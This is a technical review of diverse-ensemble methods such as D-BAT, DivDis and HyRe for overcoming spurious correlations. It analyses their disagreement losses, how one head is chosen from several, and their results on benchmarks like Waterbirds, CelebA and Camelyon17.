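The theory treats the two models symmetrically, so Pagliardini and colleagues first considered training them together, as DivDis does with its heads. They found this unstable, and although it had some success in other experiments, they advise against it because it can miss the simple rule that ERM would have found. On a two-dimensional toy problem, sequential training produced one model with a simple vertical boundary and another with a more complex one, while joint training produced two fairly complex boundaries. The simple rule is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, and the easiest feature may be the intended one.

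Sequential training makes the result depend on what model 1 learns. On Lee and colleagues' square, where ERM tends towards the diagonal, the horizontal and vertical axes each disagree with model 1 on about a quarter of the square, and no other suitable line disagrees with it more. D-BAT's second model could therefore learn the horizontal axis as easily as the vertical one, and then neither model would have the intended rule. A third model, which has to disagree with both the diagonal and the horizontal axis, would move towards the vertical one. Pagliardini and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of the square by starting from the horizontal axis.

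### Choosing the weight on disagreement

The D-BAT experiments use values of α from 1 down to 0.000001, and Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for this range. Large networks need a smaller α because they can more easily find ways to disagree on the target data without using a new feature for the source data. A smaller α also works better when the target data resemble the source data, because model 1 may then be right about most target inputs, and a strong penalty for agreement would force model 2 to make mistakes.

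A short calculation shows how the second problem arises. Take an input that occurs in both datasets, with frequency *s* in the source data and *u* in the target data, and suppose that model 1 is certain of the correct label. If model 2 gives that label a probability *p*, this input contributes −*s* ln *p* − α*u* ln(1 − *p*) to its loss. The minimum is at

*p* = *s* / (*s* + α*u*).

If the input is equally common in the source and target data and α = 1, model 2 gives the correct label a probability of only 0.5, even though the source data determine that label. The probability rises to 0.91 with α = 0.1 and to almost 1 with α = 0.0001. If the input is three times as common in the target data and α = 1, the probability falls to 0.25 and model 2 predicts the wrong label.

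On Waterbirds, where half of the validation images pair bird and background in the usual way, the best weight was 0.0001. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, it was 0.000001, the smallest value Pagliardini and colleagues tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. It is also hard to see how such a small weight has much effect. At that setting, the gradient of the agreement loss on one target input, with respect to the difference between model 2's two scores, is at most 0.000001 in magnitude. For a source example that model 2 already classifies correctly with 90% confidence, the gradient of the classification loss is 0.1 in magnitude, which is 100,000 times as large. The agreement loss could matter only once model 2 fits the source labels almost perfectly, yet Pagliardini and colleagues report a large accuracy gain on this dataset.

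α was chosen by the average accuracy of both models on labeled validation images. For Waterbirds, these images come from the same distribution as the target data, so the tuning used target labels that a user may not have, as did the tuning for the published DivDis results.

### Separate networks

Each D-BAT model is a complete network, whereas DivDis heads share a backbone. Pagliardini and colleagues justify using separate networks by citing simplicity bias. If a shared backbone has learned to ignore the harder feature, no head on top of it can recover that feature. They raise this objection against an earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which trains many classifiers on a fixed encoder and makes them sensitive to different directions in its output. They also raise it against a domain adaptation method that trains a shared feature extractor on the source labels before training two heads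 to disagree.

The objection is convincing if the backbone is frozen before disagreement training begins. It is weaker against DivDis, which updates the backbone along with the heads. The disagreement term can then lead the backbone to restore a feature it had dropped, but this is not guaranteed.

Pagliardini and colleagues also ran Teney and colleagues' method with two classifiers on images of two stacked digits, where either digit was enough to determine the label. The classifiers did not learn both digits well, while D-BAT's two models learned one each. The methods use different losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing an encoder. The classifiers also did poorly when the encoder passed the image through unchanged, which meant no learned encoder could have discarded information. Pagliardini and colleagues suspect that two networks can respond to different directions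 and still encode the same information. They add that the method might need more classifiers, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

Separate networks require more computation. Training five models takes roughly five times as much as training one, and every target input must pass through the new model and all the earlier ones. For the three largest datasets, tuning and training took about two weeks on a single GPU.

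### Theorem 3.1: two equally good features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a very small example. Each input has two binary features, *C* and *S*, which might be color and shape. In the source data, half of the examples have *C* = *S* = 0 and label 0, and the other half have *C* = *S* = 1 and label 1. Model 1 has learned to output *C* and ignore *S*. The target data contain the other two combinations, equally often. In this setting, the model 2 that minimizes the D-BAT loss outputs *S* and ignores *C*.

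The proof goes through the four possible inputs:

| *C* | *S* | Dataset | Model 1's output | Model 2's output | What determines model 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Source | 0 | 0 | The label |
| 1 | 1 | Source | 1 | 1 | The label |
| 1 | 0 | Target | 1 | 0 | The agreement loss |
| 0 | 1 | Target | 0 | 1 | The agreement loss |

On the third input, model 1 gives class 1 a probability of 1, so the agreement loss simplifies to −ln *p*₂(0). It reaches its minimum of zero when model 2 is certain of class 0. By the same reasoning, the loss on the fourth input is lowest when model 2 is certain of class 1. Model 2's outputs then equal *S* in every row.

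The argument depends on the two target rows. If the target data contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, model 2 could disagree with model 1 only by contradicting the source labels, and training would not push it to learn about the animal. The target data must combine the features in ways that the source data do not. Pagliardini and colleagues call such combinations counterfactual correlations. The target inputs need not come from the deployment distribution, and some of the D-BAT experiments use quite different images.

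The proof also requires that the target data contain neither of the two source combinations. On those inputs, both models would have to predict the label with certainty, which would make the agreement loss infinite. In practice, the weight α softens this conflict, as in the calculation above.

Another difficulty is that the theorem considers only four inputs. For these inputs, "output *S*" and "output *C*, but reverse the answer whenever the two features differ" are the same function. They are different functions on real images, but the theorem can't rule out the reversal because its inputs have no properties besides *S* and *C* that a model could use to tell target from source.

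### More than two classes

The agreement loss needs two probabilities per model. When there are more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues select one class and add up the probabilities of all the others, so each prediction becomes "this class" or "any other class". The selected class can be either model 1's top prediction or model 2's, and they report that both worked well. Their published algorithm uses the top prediction of the model being trained, because this takes slightly less computation when there are several earlier models to compare it with.

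For an ensemble of more than two models, D-BAT averages the agreement loss over all the earlier models. The printed algorithm divides the sum by *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of earlier models. This is presumably a misprint for *m*, because it would mean dividing by zero when there is only one earlier model.

The two ways of selecting the class can give quite different losses. Suppose that model 1 gives class A a probability of 1. If model 2 gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its top prediction is also A, and the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 either way. Now suppose that model 2's probabilities shift slightly to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so that its top prediction becomes B. If model 1 selects the class, the loss falls to −ln 0.7 = 0.36, as it should. If model 2 selects the class, the loss rises to −ln 0.4 = 0.92, even though the models now disagree. It falls below 0.51 again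 only when model 2 gives B a probability above 0.6, so a model that starts out agreeing has to pass through higher losses to get there.

### Whether minimizing the loss maximizes disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg point out two problems with D-BAT's loss when there are many classes. It can be small even when the models agree, and it is not a convex function of the model's scores, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum. Suppose there are 65 classes and model 1 is certain of one of them. Model 2 could give this class a probability of 0.02 and spread the rest evenly, at about 0.015 each. Both models would then predict the same class, yet the agreement loss would be only 0.02. Neither problem arises with two classes and a fully confident model 1, because the agreement loss is then the ordinary logistic loss with the label reversed.

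*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of problem more generally. A surrogate is a smooth loss used in place of a count that gradient descent can't optimize directly. It is Bayes consistent if minimizing it always brings the count to its best value too, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. If a surrogate lacks this property, even perfect training can produce the wrong answer, though having it doesn't guarantee good results with a real network and a finite dataset.

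D-BAT's true objective is to maximize α times the rate at which model 2 disagrees with model 1 on the target data, minus model 2's error rate on the source data. Suppose again that model 1 correctly labels an input with source frequency *s* and target frequency *u*. Model 2 does best to give the same label if *s* is greater than α*u*, and any other label if *s* is smaller. The best prediction under a consistent surrogate must switch at the same point.

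Marchant and colleagues prove that, with *K* > 2 classes, two existing losses switch the predicted label at the wrong point. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, which compares the score of the unwanted class with the average score of the others, switches when *s*/(α*u*) equals *K*/(2*K* − 2). A loss by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, which rewards an even spread of probability over the other classes, switches at 1/(*K* − 1). With ten classes these values are 0.56 and 0.11, when both should be 1. For example, if an input is twice as common in the target data and α = 1, the ideal model under Ginsberg and colleagues' loss gives the original label a probability of 1/3 and each of the nine other classes 0.07. The model therefore still predicts the original label, although changing it would increase the true quantity.

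Marchant and colleagues propose −ln(1 − *p*(*y*)) as a replacement, where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the class it should avoid. They present a proof that this loss is Bayes consistent for any number of classes. The proof works for two classes but seems to fail for three or more, because it assumes that the top class always has a probability above one half. Suppose there are three classes and α*u* is 1.5 times *s*. The loss is then at its minimum when *p*(*y*) = 0.4, however the remaining 0.6 is divided. If the other two classes get 0.3 each, the model still predicts *y*, although it should now disagree. Some other divisions lead the model to disagree, but consistency requires every minimizer to do so.

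The loss still did well in experiments. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on 130 combinations of datasets and models, and their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. They also compared it with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss in a test for harmful changes in heart disease data with five classes. With only ten target examples, the chance of ranking a changed sample above an unchanged one was 0.908 with their loss and 0.821 with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss.

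Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no formal guarantee of consistency. The following check is a derivation of its own and comes from neither paper. Let *q* be the probability that model 1 gives to its top class *y*, and let model 1 select the class. The agreement loss is then

−ln [ *q*(1 − *p*₂(*y*)) + (1 − *q*) *p*₂(*y*) ].

If model 1 is fully confident, *q* is 1 and this becomes −ln(1 − *p*₂(*y*)), which is the loss that Marchant and colleagues propose. D-BAT's loss with two classes is therefore consistent in this case. If model 2 selects the class, the formulas match only when both models have the same top prediction.

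D-BAT's loss is consistent only when model 1 is fully confident. With two classes, minimizing the combined loss makes model 2 switch when *s*/(α*u*) equals 2*q* − 1, where *q* is model 1's confidence. At 90% confidence, this is 0.8 instead of 1. On inputs that resemble the source data, however, model 1 is usually more confident, and at 99% the switch comes at 0.98.

The equivalence makes one earlier result puzzling. Rosenfeld and Garg reported that D-BAT's loss produced smaller discrepancies than their own loss, but Marchant and colleagues found that nearly the same formula usually did better. The difference might come from which model selects the class, or from using model 1's probabilities instead of its top prediction.

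The switching point affects only inputs that occur in both datasets, so it probably matters more for error bounds than for D-BAT. A cow on sand never occurs in completely correlated source data, so *s* is zero and all of these losses push model 2 to disagree. Where the datasets do overlap, the source labels already give the answer. A model that correctly maximizes the discrepancy would learn to contradict those labels, so a loss that switches too late does less damage there.

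The same overlap can make error bounds too pessimistic, as *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) shows with synthetic data. A critic that disagrees with the model on inputs well covered by the source data makes the model look worse than it is. Mishra and Liu therefore discount disagreement in the overlapping region, which makes their bounds less pessimistic but still valid. A D-BAT user could similarly remove target inputs that closely resemble labeled ones, which would also allow a larger α.

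## Choosing one head or combining them

DivDis and D-BAT both produce several classifiers that fit the source labels, so the user needs other information to choose one, or can keep them all and average their predictions. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) write that diverse ensembles provide candidates for model selection and help detect inputs unlike the training data.

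### Labeling a few target inputs

DivDis normally chooses a head by active querying. For each target input, it adds up the absolute differences between the predictions of every pair of heads. A person labels the *m* inputs with the highest totals, and the user keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues set *m* to 16 in most experiments and to 1 on the toy problem and MNIST-CIFAR.

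Suppose one head classifies by background and the other by animal, both with 90% confidence. For a cow on grass, each gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, so the difference is zero. For a cow in the desert, the background head gives "cow" 0.1 and the animal head gives it 0.9, and the difference of 0.8 puts the picture at the top of the list. Once a person labels it "cow", the animal head has one correct answer and the background head has none. A camel on grass would work equally well, but labeling the cow on grass wouldn't help choose between the heads because both get it right.

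The alternative is random querying, which labels a random sample of target inputs. People can do this before training, because the sample doesn't depend on the heads. But many of the labels will go to inputs where the heads agree. If both heads follow their features perfectly, one labeled input where they disagree is enough to choose between them. The chance that *m* random labels include such an input is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ, where *r* is the mix rate. Reaching a 95% chance takes 5 labels at a mix rate of 50%, 29 at 10% and 299 at 1%.

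Real heads make mistakes, so a single label can favour the worse head. Suppose two heads disagree on a share *d* of the target inputs and their accuracies differ by Δ. With two classes, exactly one head is right whenever they disagree, and the better head is right in a share (1 + Δ/*d*)/2 of those cases. On MNIST-CIFAR, the photograph head was right on a little over 75% of target images, and a head that uses the digit is right on half. If they disagree on half the images, the photograph head is right in only about 75% of the disagreements. If sixteen randomly chosen disagreements were labeled, it would be right on most of them about 97% of the time.

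Lee and colleagues found that one actively chosen label was enough to pick the better head on MNIST-CIFAR, while random querying worked with 32 labels. Active querying probably beat the 75% figure because it selects images on which both heads are confident, and confident heads make fewer errors.

Choosing a head from a single label is still risky, especially as Waterbirds and CelebA both contain some wrong labels. Accuracy on actively chosen inputs is also a poor estimate of accuracy on the target data. If two heads give opposite answers on all 16 inputs, their scores add up to 100%, and one will usually score higher even if neither has learned anything useful. A close split, such as nine to seven, would be a warning of this, but a single label can't show how close the split is.

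### Looking at what each head uses

Choosing a head sometimes requires no target labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a classifier's output, so a person can compare the heat maps of two heads on a source image and keep the head that relies on the right region. Lee and colleagues suggest automating this comparison for datasets that already have boxes or outlines around their objects, such as ImageNet and COCO.

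In a test of the manual version on MNIST-CIFAR, both heads predicted the same label for a source image, but one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the photograph. Anyone who knows that the photograph is the intended feature can choose the right head from that one image. Six more images were just as clear.

MNIST-CIFAR is an easy case for Grad-CAM, though, because its two features occupy separate halves of the image. Grad-CAM should also distinguish a head that relies on a cow from one that relies on the sand around it. It would be much less helpful for the CelebA-CC task in which the label is an open mouth and the spurious feature is lipstick, since the heat maps for both heads should highlight the mouth without showing which of the two features each head detects.

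### How many labels guarantee the right choice

Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels that random querying needs. Let Δ now be the gap in target error between the best of *N* heads and the second best. To select the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

*m* = 2 (ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

random target inputs. The proof starts from the fact that the choice can go wrong only if the measured error of some head is off by at least Δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements strays from its true value, gives this a probability of at most 2 exp(−*m*Δ²/2) for each head. Adding up over *N* heads, setting the total equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

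The size of the network and the number of target inputs don't matter, and the number of heads matters only through its logarithm. The gap matters a great deal. For a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the formula gives:

| Accuracy gap between the two best heads | Labels with 2 heads | Labels with 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | 54 |
| 30 points | 98 | 149 |
| 20 points | 220 | 335 |
| 10 points | 877 | 1,337 |
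| 5 points | 3,506 | 5,348 |

These numbers are far higher than the 16 labels that DivDis uses, partly because the bound has to hold in the worst case. For two perfect heads at a mix rate of 50%, the gap is 50 points and the bound requires 36 labels, although 5 would be enough. At a mix rate of 5%, the bound requires 3,506 labels, although 59 would be enough.

A small accuracy gap between heads often means that choosing the wrong one does little harm, except when the conflicting cases are rare. At a mix rate of 5%, a background head is on average only 5 points less accurate than the animal head, but it gets every cow on sand wrong. Active querying is most valuable here because it can find a cow on sand directly. The bound doesn't cover active querying, since its proof requires a random sample.

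### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues tested label efficiency on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labeled target examples. DivDis used these labels only to choose between its two heads, querying them either actively or at random. Lee and colleagues compared it with two methods given the same number of labels. One was ERM on the completely correlated source data plus the labeled examples, all from the minority groups. The other was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which first trains a network by ERM and then retrains its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

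DFR used the labels much more effectively than ERM, and DivDis outperformed both, even with random querying. Lee and colleagues write that DivDis did better with 4 labels than the other two methods did with 128.

The result makes sense because the methods have to learn different amounts from the labels. Choosing between two heads only requires answering one yes-or-no question. In Waterbirds-CC, bird and background conflict in half the target images, so four randomly chosen images include at least one conflict about 94% of the time. DFR has to fit a layer of weights, and with 128 labels it has only 32 images per group. For ERM, 128 minority images make up less than 3% of the training set. Even with the 240 minority images in ordinary Waterbirds, ERM reaches only 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

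But DivDis had also trained on the unlabeled target images, which ERM and DFR did not use. The comparison therefore shows that unlabeled images plus 4 labels can work better than 128 labels alone. ERM and DFR had an advantage too, because someone who knew the groups had to pick minority images or balance the set. Once DivDis has chosen the better head, more labels don't help it, whereas retraining can keep improving with them.

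### When no head has learned the intended feature

Selecting the best head doesn't help much if none of the heads has learned the intended feature. Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to an ordinary ensemble of two networks on Waterbirds-CC, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Presumably both networks had learned to rely on the background, so there was no better one to select.

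More heads don't guarantee a good candidate either. With two classes and four target pictures, there are six ways to label exactly two correctly and one way to label all four wrong. Any two of these seven labelings agree on at most two pictures, so seven heads could all disagree with each other on at least half the inputs without any exceeding 50% accuracy. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that for *n* target inputs and two classes, 2*n* − 1 hypotheses can be this diverse while none has more than 50% accuracy. They conclude that diversity must be combined with a bias towards rules that generalize, which in practice comes from the network's architecture and pretraining.

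The theorem shows that such a set exists and not that training would find it. In experiments, however, extra candidates also failed to help. On Waterbirds-CC with the second-best choice of network for each method, Benoit and colleagues recorded these worst-group accuracies for the best hypothesis:

| Method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
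| DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

Adding a D-BAT model leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the best score can't fall. It stayed at 57.1%, so the third, fourth and fifth models were never better than the best of the first two.

### Scores that assume a perfect choice

In these experiments, Benoit and colleagues picked the best hypothesis with an oracle, which uses the true labels of the evaluation data. This is common. On the images made of four small pictures, Lee and colleagues report the most accurate head for each small picture. Daniels and colleagues tune their method without target labels, but they use test labels to match heads to features in their main comparison.

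Pagliardini and colleagues choose the better D-BAT model by its accuracy on labeled validation data, which is more realistic but still needs more than a handful of labels. For Office-Home, which contains photographs and drawings of everyday objects, the validation images come from the same domain as the test images, even when the unlabeled images come from another. For Camelyon17, the validation and test images come from different hospitals, so the chosen model has to work at a new hospital.

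Choosing the head with an oracle is a reasonable way to check whether training produced a good candidate, but it doesn't show what a user without labels would get. If one head scores 80% on the worst group and the other 10%, the reported score is 80%, but a user who picks at random can expect 45%. When the heads differ that much, a few well-chosen labels would usually identify the better one, so the oracle score is a fair estimate of what a user who can get those labels would achieve. The estimate is less reliable when the heads' scores are close or the conflicting cases are hard to find.

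Taking the best of several scores also inflates the result by chance. On the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, the better of two heads that guess at random would score about 52% on average, and the best of twenty about 57%. This effect is minor with two heads. Comparing the better head with a single ERM model is a larger problem, because the ERM model's score isn't chosen from several. The fairest baseline is an ordinary ensemble with the same selection step, like the one that scored 36.0% above.

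### Averaging the models

Pagliardini and colleagues also propose keeping all the D-BAT models and averaging their predicted probabilities. Suppose two models each give "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a cow on grass. Their average is also 0.95. If they give 0.05 and 0.95 for a picture of a cow in the desert, the average is 0.5, so the ensemble is uncertain even though both models are confident. A system could then pass the picture to a person.

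They first tested this with handwritten digits. They trained ensembles of two small networks to tell zeros from ones, and the D-BAT ensembles used the digits 2 to 9 and random crops as target data. They then combined a zero and a one pixel by pixel, as *t* × one + (1 − *t*) × zero, with *t* between −1 and 2. The image is an ordinary zero at *t* = 0 and an ordinary one at *t* = 1, and an ideal classifier would be confident at those two points and uncertain everywhere else.

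All the ensembles had about 99% accuracy on real digits. On average over 20 random seeds, ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes and confident about the distorted images beyond either digit. D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the distorted images. But the results varied a lot from run to run. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that the uncertainty is a by-product of diversity, and two models can be diverse in many ways. A single D-BAT ensemble might therefore still be confident about some of the distorted images.

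The other test used ensembles of four larger networks, trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. D-BAT used the other five classes as target data, with α = 0.2. The test images came from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, so every confident prediction was a mistake. Over five seeds, ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, and so did MC-Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and averages 20 predictions. With D-BAT, most of these probabilities were below 0.7. Four fully confident models would average at least 0.75 if three of them agreed, so the D-BAT models must have either disagreed more than that or been less sure individually. Accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2% for D-BAT, slightly below the 92% for ordinary ensembles and above the 90.4% for MC-Dropout.

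Only D-BAT was trained on unlabeled photographs of unfamiliar objects, which probably explains part of its advantage. A useful comparison would have been a single network trained to assign equal probability to every class on the same photographs. Still, D-BAT was also uncertain on classes absent from its target data, which is encouraging.

Averaging lowers accuracy when one model is right and the other is wrong. On Camelyon17, with unlabeled images from the test hospital, the better D-BAT model reached 93.1% and the average of the two reached 91.9%. With unlabeled images from another hospital, the figures were 88.8% and 85.9%. On Office-Home, averaging helped (52.7% against 51.1%), perhaps because the two models made different mistakes and neither was clearly better. Using disagreement as a sign of uncertainty is also of limited use when the heads disagree too often. If two heads disagree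 on half the target data, an ensemble that defers to a person whenever they disagree leaves that half for the person to label.

### Reweighting many heads

Another option, between picking one head and treating them all equally, is to weight the heads by their accuracy on a few labeled examples. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HyRe. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn worked on both HyRe and DivDis. All *K* heads start with weight 1/*K*. After some labels come in, head *k* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*L*ₖ), where *L*ₖ is the number of examples it got wrong. Each mistake therefore multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

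One labeled image of a cow in the desert gives the animal head a weight of 0.73 and the background head 0.27. Five such labels give 0.993 and 0.007. HyRe thus moves gradually towards one head, and a single wrong label does limited damage because HyRe counts mistakes. When Lee and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, which has no upper limit, one bad example could almost eliminate a head. On a set of questions that a chatbot should decline to answer, accuracy after ten labels was 62.3% with cross-entropy and 71.3% when they counted mistakes.

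HyRe trains many heads, typically 100, on one backbone without a disagreement loss or target data. It adds to each head the output of a small random network whose weights never change. These fixed networks keep the heads from becoming identical. The 100 heads increase the size of a two-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%.

The main application is to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people would prefer them. Here several rules can fit the data because people want different things, and a label is a pair of responses with the preferred one marked. RewardBench is a suite of 27 preference datasets. The table gives overall accuracy for three reward models, with the labels counted per dataset, so ten labels means 270 in total:

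| | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 85.3% | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 86.4% | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 87.2% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best single head, chosen on test data | 88.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Best weights, chosen on test data | 90.0% | 93.1% | 97.2% |

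The gains are modest. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, one label made the result worse, and five labels beat the original model by only 0.1 points. The last two rows show how much using an oracle can overstate a method's performance. The best single head scored 1.4 to 2.1 points above the result with ten labels, but part of that difference is probably luck because there were 100 heads to choose from.

Reweighting can adapt the same heads to conflicting aims. On a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, equal weights gave 66.3% on helpfulness and 50.9% on harmlessness. Reweighting with harmlessness labels changed these to 64.2% and 57.7%, while helpfulness labels gave 68.4% and 51.2%. Fine-tuning the whole model gave a higher score on the target aim but a much lower one on the other, with 32.1% and 73.3% after training on harmlessness data and 73.0% and 32.6% after training on helpfulness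 data.

Active querying mattered much less than it did for DivDis. With one label, random choice was about a percentage point better than either active method. With 40 labels, the best active method reached 89.8% and random choice 88.8%. This is probably because the predictions of 100 heads overlap, so a few labeled inputs can't separate them as decisively as they can separate a head that relies on the animal from one that relies on the background.

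Reweighting also depends on at least one head being good. On Camelyon17, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, though its results varied by several points between runs. DivDis reached 90.4% using unlabeled target images. On four other datasets with natural shifts between training and test data, HyRe made essentially no difference. Lee and colleagues suspect that their heads couldn't express the rules those datasets required.

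They also report that, in early experiments, explicit disagreement terms often produced diverse but inaccurate heads, which is why they preferred random networks. They give no figures for this. Their one completely correlated task is synthetic, with five input coordinates that are all positive in one class and all negative in the other. On this task, HyRe beat fine-tuning when labels were scarce but did worse when they were plentiful. The task is a much weaker test than Waterbirds-CC because its five coordinates are equally easy to learn, so random variation already produces different rules. In Waterbirds-CC, networks tend to learn the background instead of the bird.

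## Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and other benchmarks

Few of the published scores for DivDis and D-BAT are comparable. Lee and colleagues mostly report worst-group accuracy and choose between heads with 16 target labels. Pagliardini and colleagues report average accuracy and choose between models with a labeled validation set. The original experiments used these setups:

| Method and benchmark | Metric | Target data | How the better classifier was chosen |
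|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis: Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, MultiNLI-CC | Worst-group accuracy | Original validation set | 16 target labels |
| DivDis: Waterbirds, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | Probably the same | 16 target labels |
| DivDis: Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Images from the validation hospital | 16 target labels |
| D-BAT: colored digits and domino images | Average accuracy | Inputs like the test inputs | Labeled validation set |
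| D-BAT: Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Validation set | Same images, with labels |
| D-BAT: Office-Home, Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Inputs from the test domain or hospital | Labeled validation set |

### DivDis under complete correlation

DivDis did best on the completely correlated tasks that Lee and colleagues designed for it. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, uses group labels to give more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

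| Task (intended / spurious feature) | Guessing | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC 1 (open mouth / lipstick) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC 2 (attractive / smile) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC 3 (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 50.0% | 71.9% | – | 83.7% | 67.1% |
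| CelebA-CC 4 (heavy makeup / big lips) | 50.0% | 23.0% | – | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC (meaning / negation words) | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Two cells are blank because the paper's two tables give conflicting figures for Just Train Twice on the CelebA-CC tasks.

Just Train Twice and Group DRO were bound to perform poorly here because they give more weight to unusual examples, such as waterbirds on land, and the source data contain none. They also had no access to the target images, and Lee and colleagues call the comparison naive. The ordinary two-network ensemble is a better baseline. It scored 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC, or 36.0% with the same selection step as DivDis. The method of Teney and colleagues scored 33.4%. DivDis was about 46 points ahead of the ensemble, although the ensemble did not train on the target images either.

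The size of the gain over a single ERM network is less certain. Lee and colleagues report 7.0% for ERM on Waterbirds-CC, far below their own two-network ensemble. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* reports 30.33% for ERM under complete correlation, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 46.4%, with a spread of 6.9 points. The papers may not have used exactly the same images. DivDis beats all three figures, by 36 to 75 points.

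DivDis did worse than ERM on only one task, the one with wavy hair and high cheekbones, where its average accuracy was 80.6% compared with 87.0% for ERM. Ordinary training apparently already relied on hair, the intended feature. When the intended feature is also the easy one to learn, making two heads disagree helps little and can make the result worse.

On MultiNLI-CC, the spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that tend to accompany contradictions. Just Train Twice and DivDis had almost the same average accuracy (80.0% and 79.9%), but DivDis was 31 points more accurate on the worst group.

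Lee and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between collapsed lungs and chest drains in X-rays. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. For patients with no drain, AUC was 0.717 with ERM and 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it was 0.904 with ERM and 0.902 with DivDis. Pseudo-labeling, which trains a network on its own predictions for the unlabeled images, scored 0.721 on patients without a drain, so the extra images alone explain little of DivDis's gain.

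The improvement is much smaller than those on Waterbirds-CC, and DivDis still did much worse on untreated patients than on treated ones. The target data also contained equal numbers of images with and without a drain. To balance the data this way, a user must already suspect that drains are a problem and label which images contain them.

### DivDis on standard Waterbirds and CelebA

In the standard datasets, some source images break the correlation, so methods that reweight examples have something to work with. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with three of them, using scores from the paper that introduced Just Train Twice. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the hardest examples. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one deliberately biased network and gives a second network more weight on the examples that the first finds difficult. Each method has two worst-group scores, depending on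 whether its settings were tuned for worst-group or average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 36.1% |

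DivDis is the best method on both datasets by a wide margin when tuned on average accuracy. On Waterbirds it also comes within about a point of Just Train Twice when both are tuned on worst-group accuracy. Both DivDis figures for Waterbirds appear in the grid of results that Lee and colleagues published to study tuning, where 85.6% is the highest worst-group score. They therefore seem to have chosen the setting and scored it on the same images, which would make 85.6% somewhat optimistic. Choosing by source accuracy would have given 84.7%, so tuning without target labels would have lowered the score by only 0.9 points on this dataset.

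On CelebA, the same DivDis setting is best on both measures, which makes the method robust to tuning, but that setting scores 26 points below a well-tuned Just Train Twice. In a second grid, averaged over three seeds, the highest worst-group accuracy was 53.7%, with an average accuracy of 84.5% at that setting. ERM reached 94.8% average accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so DivDis seems to have lost about ten points of average accuracy while gaining roughly 13 points on blond men.

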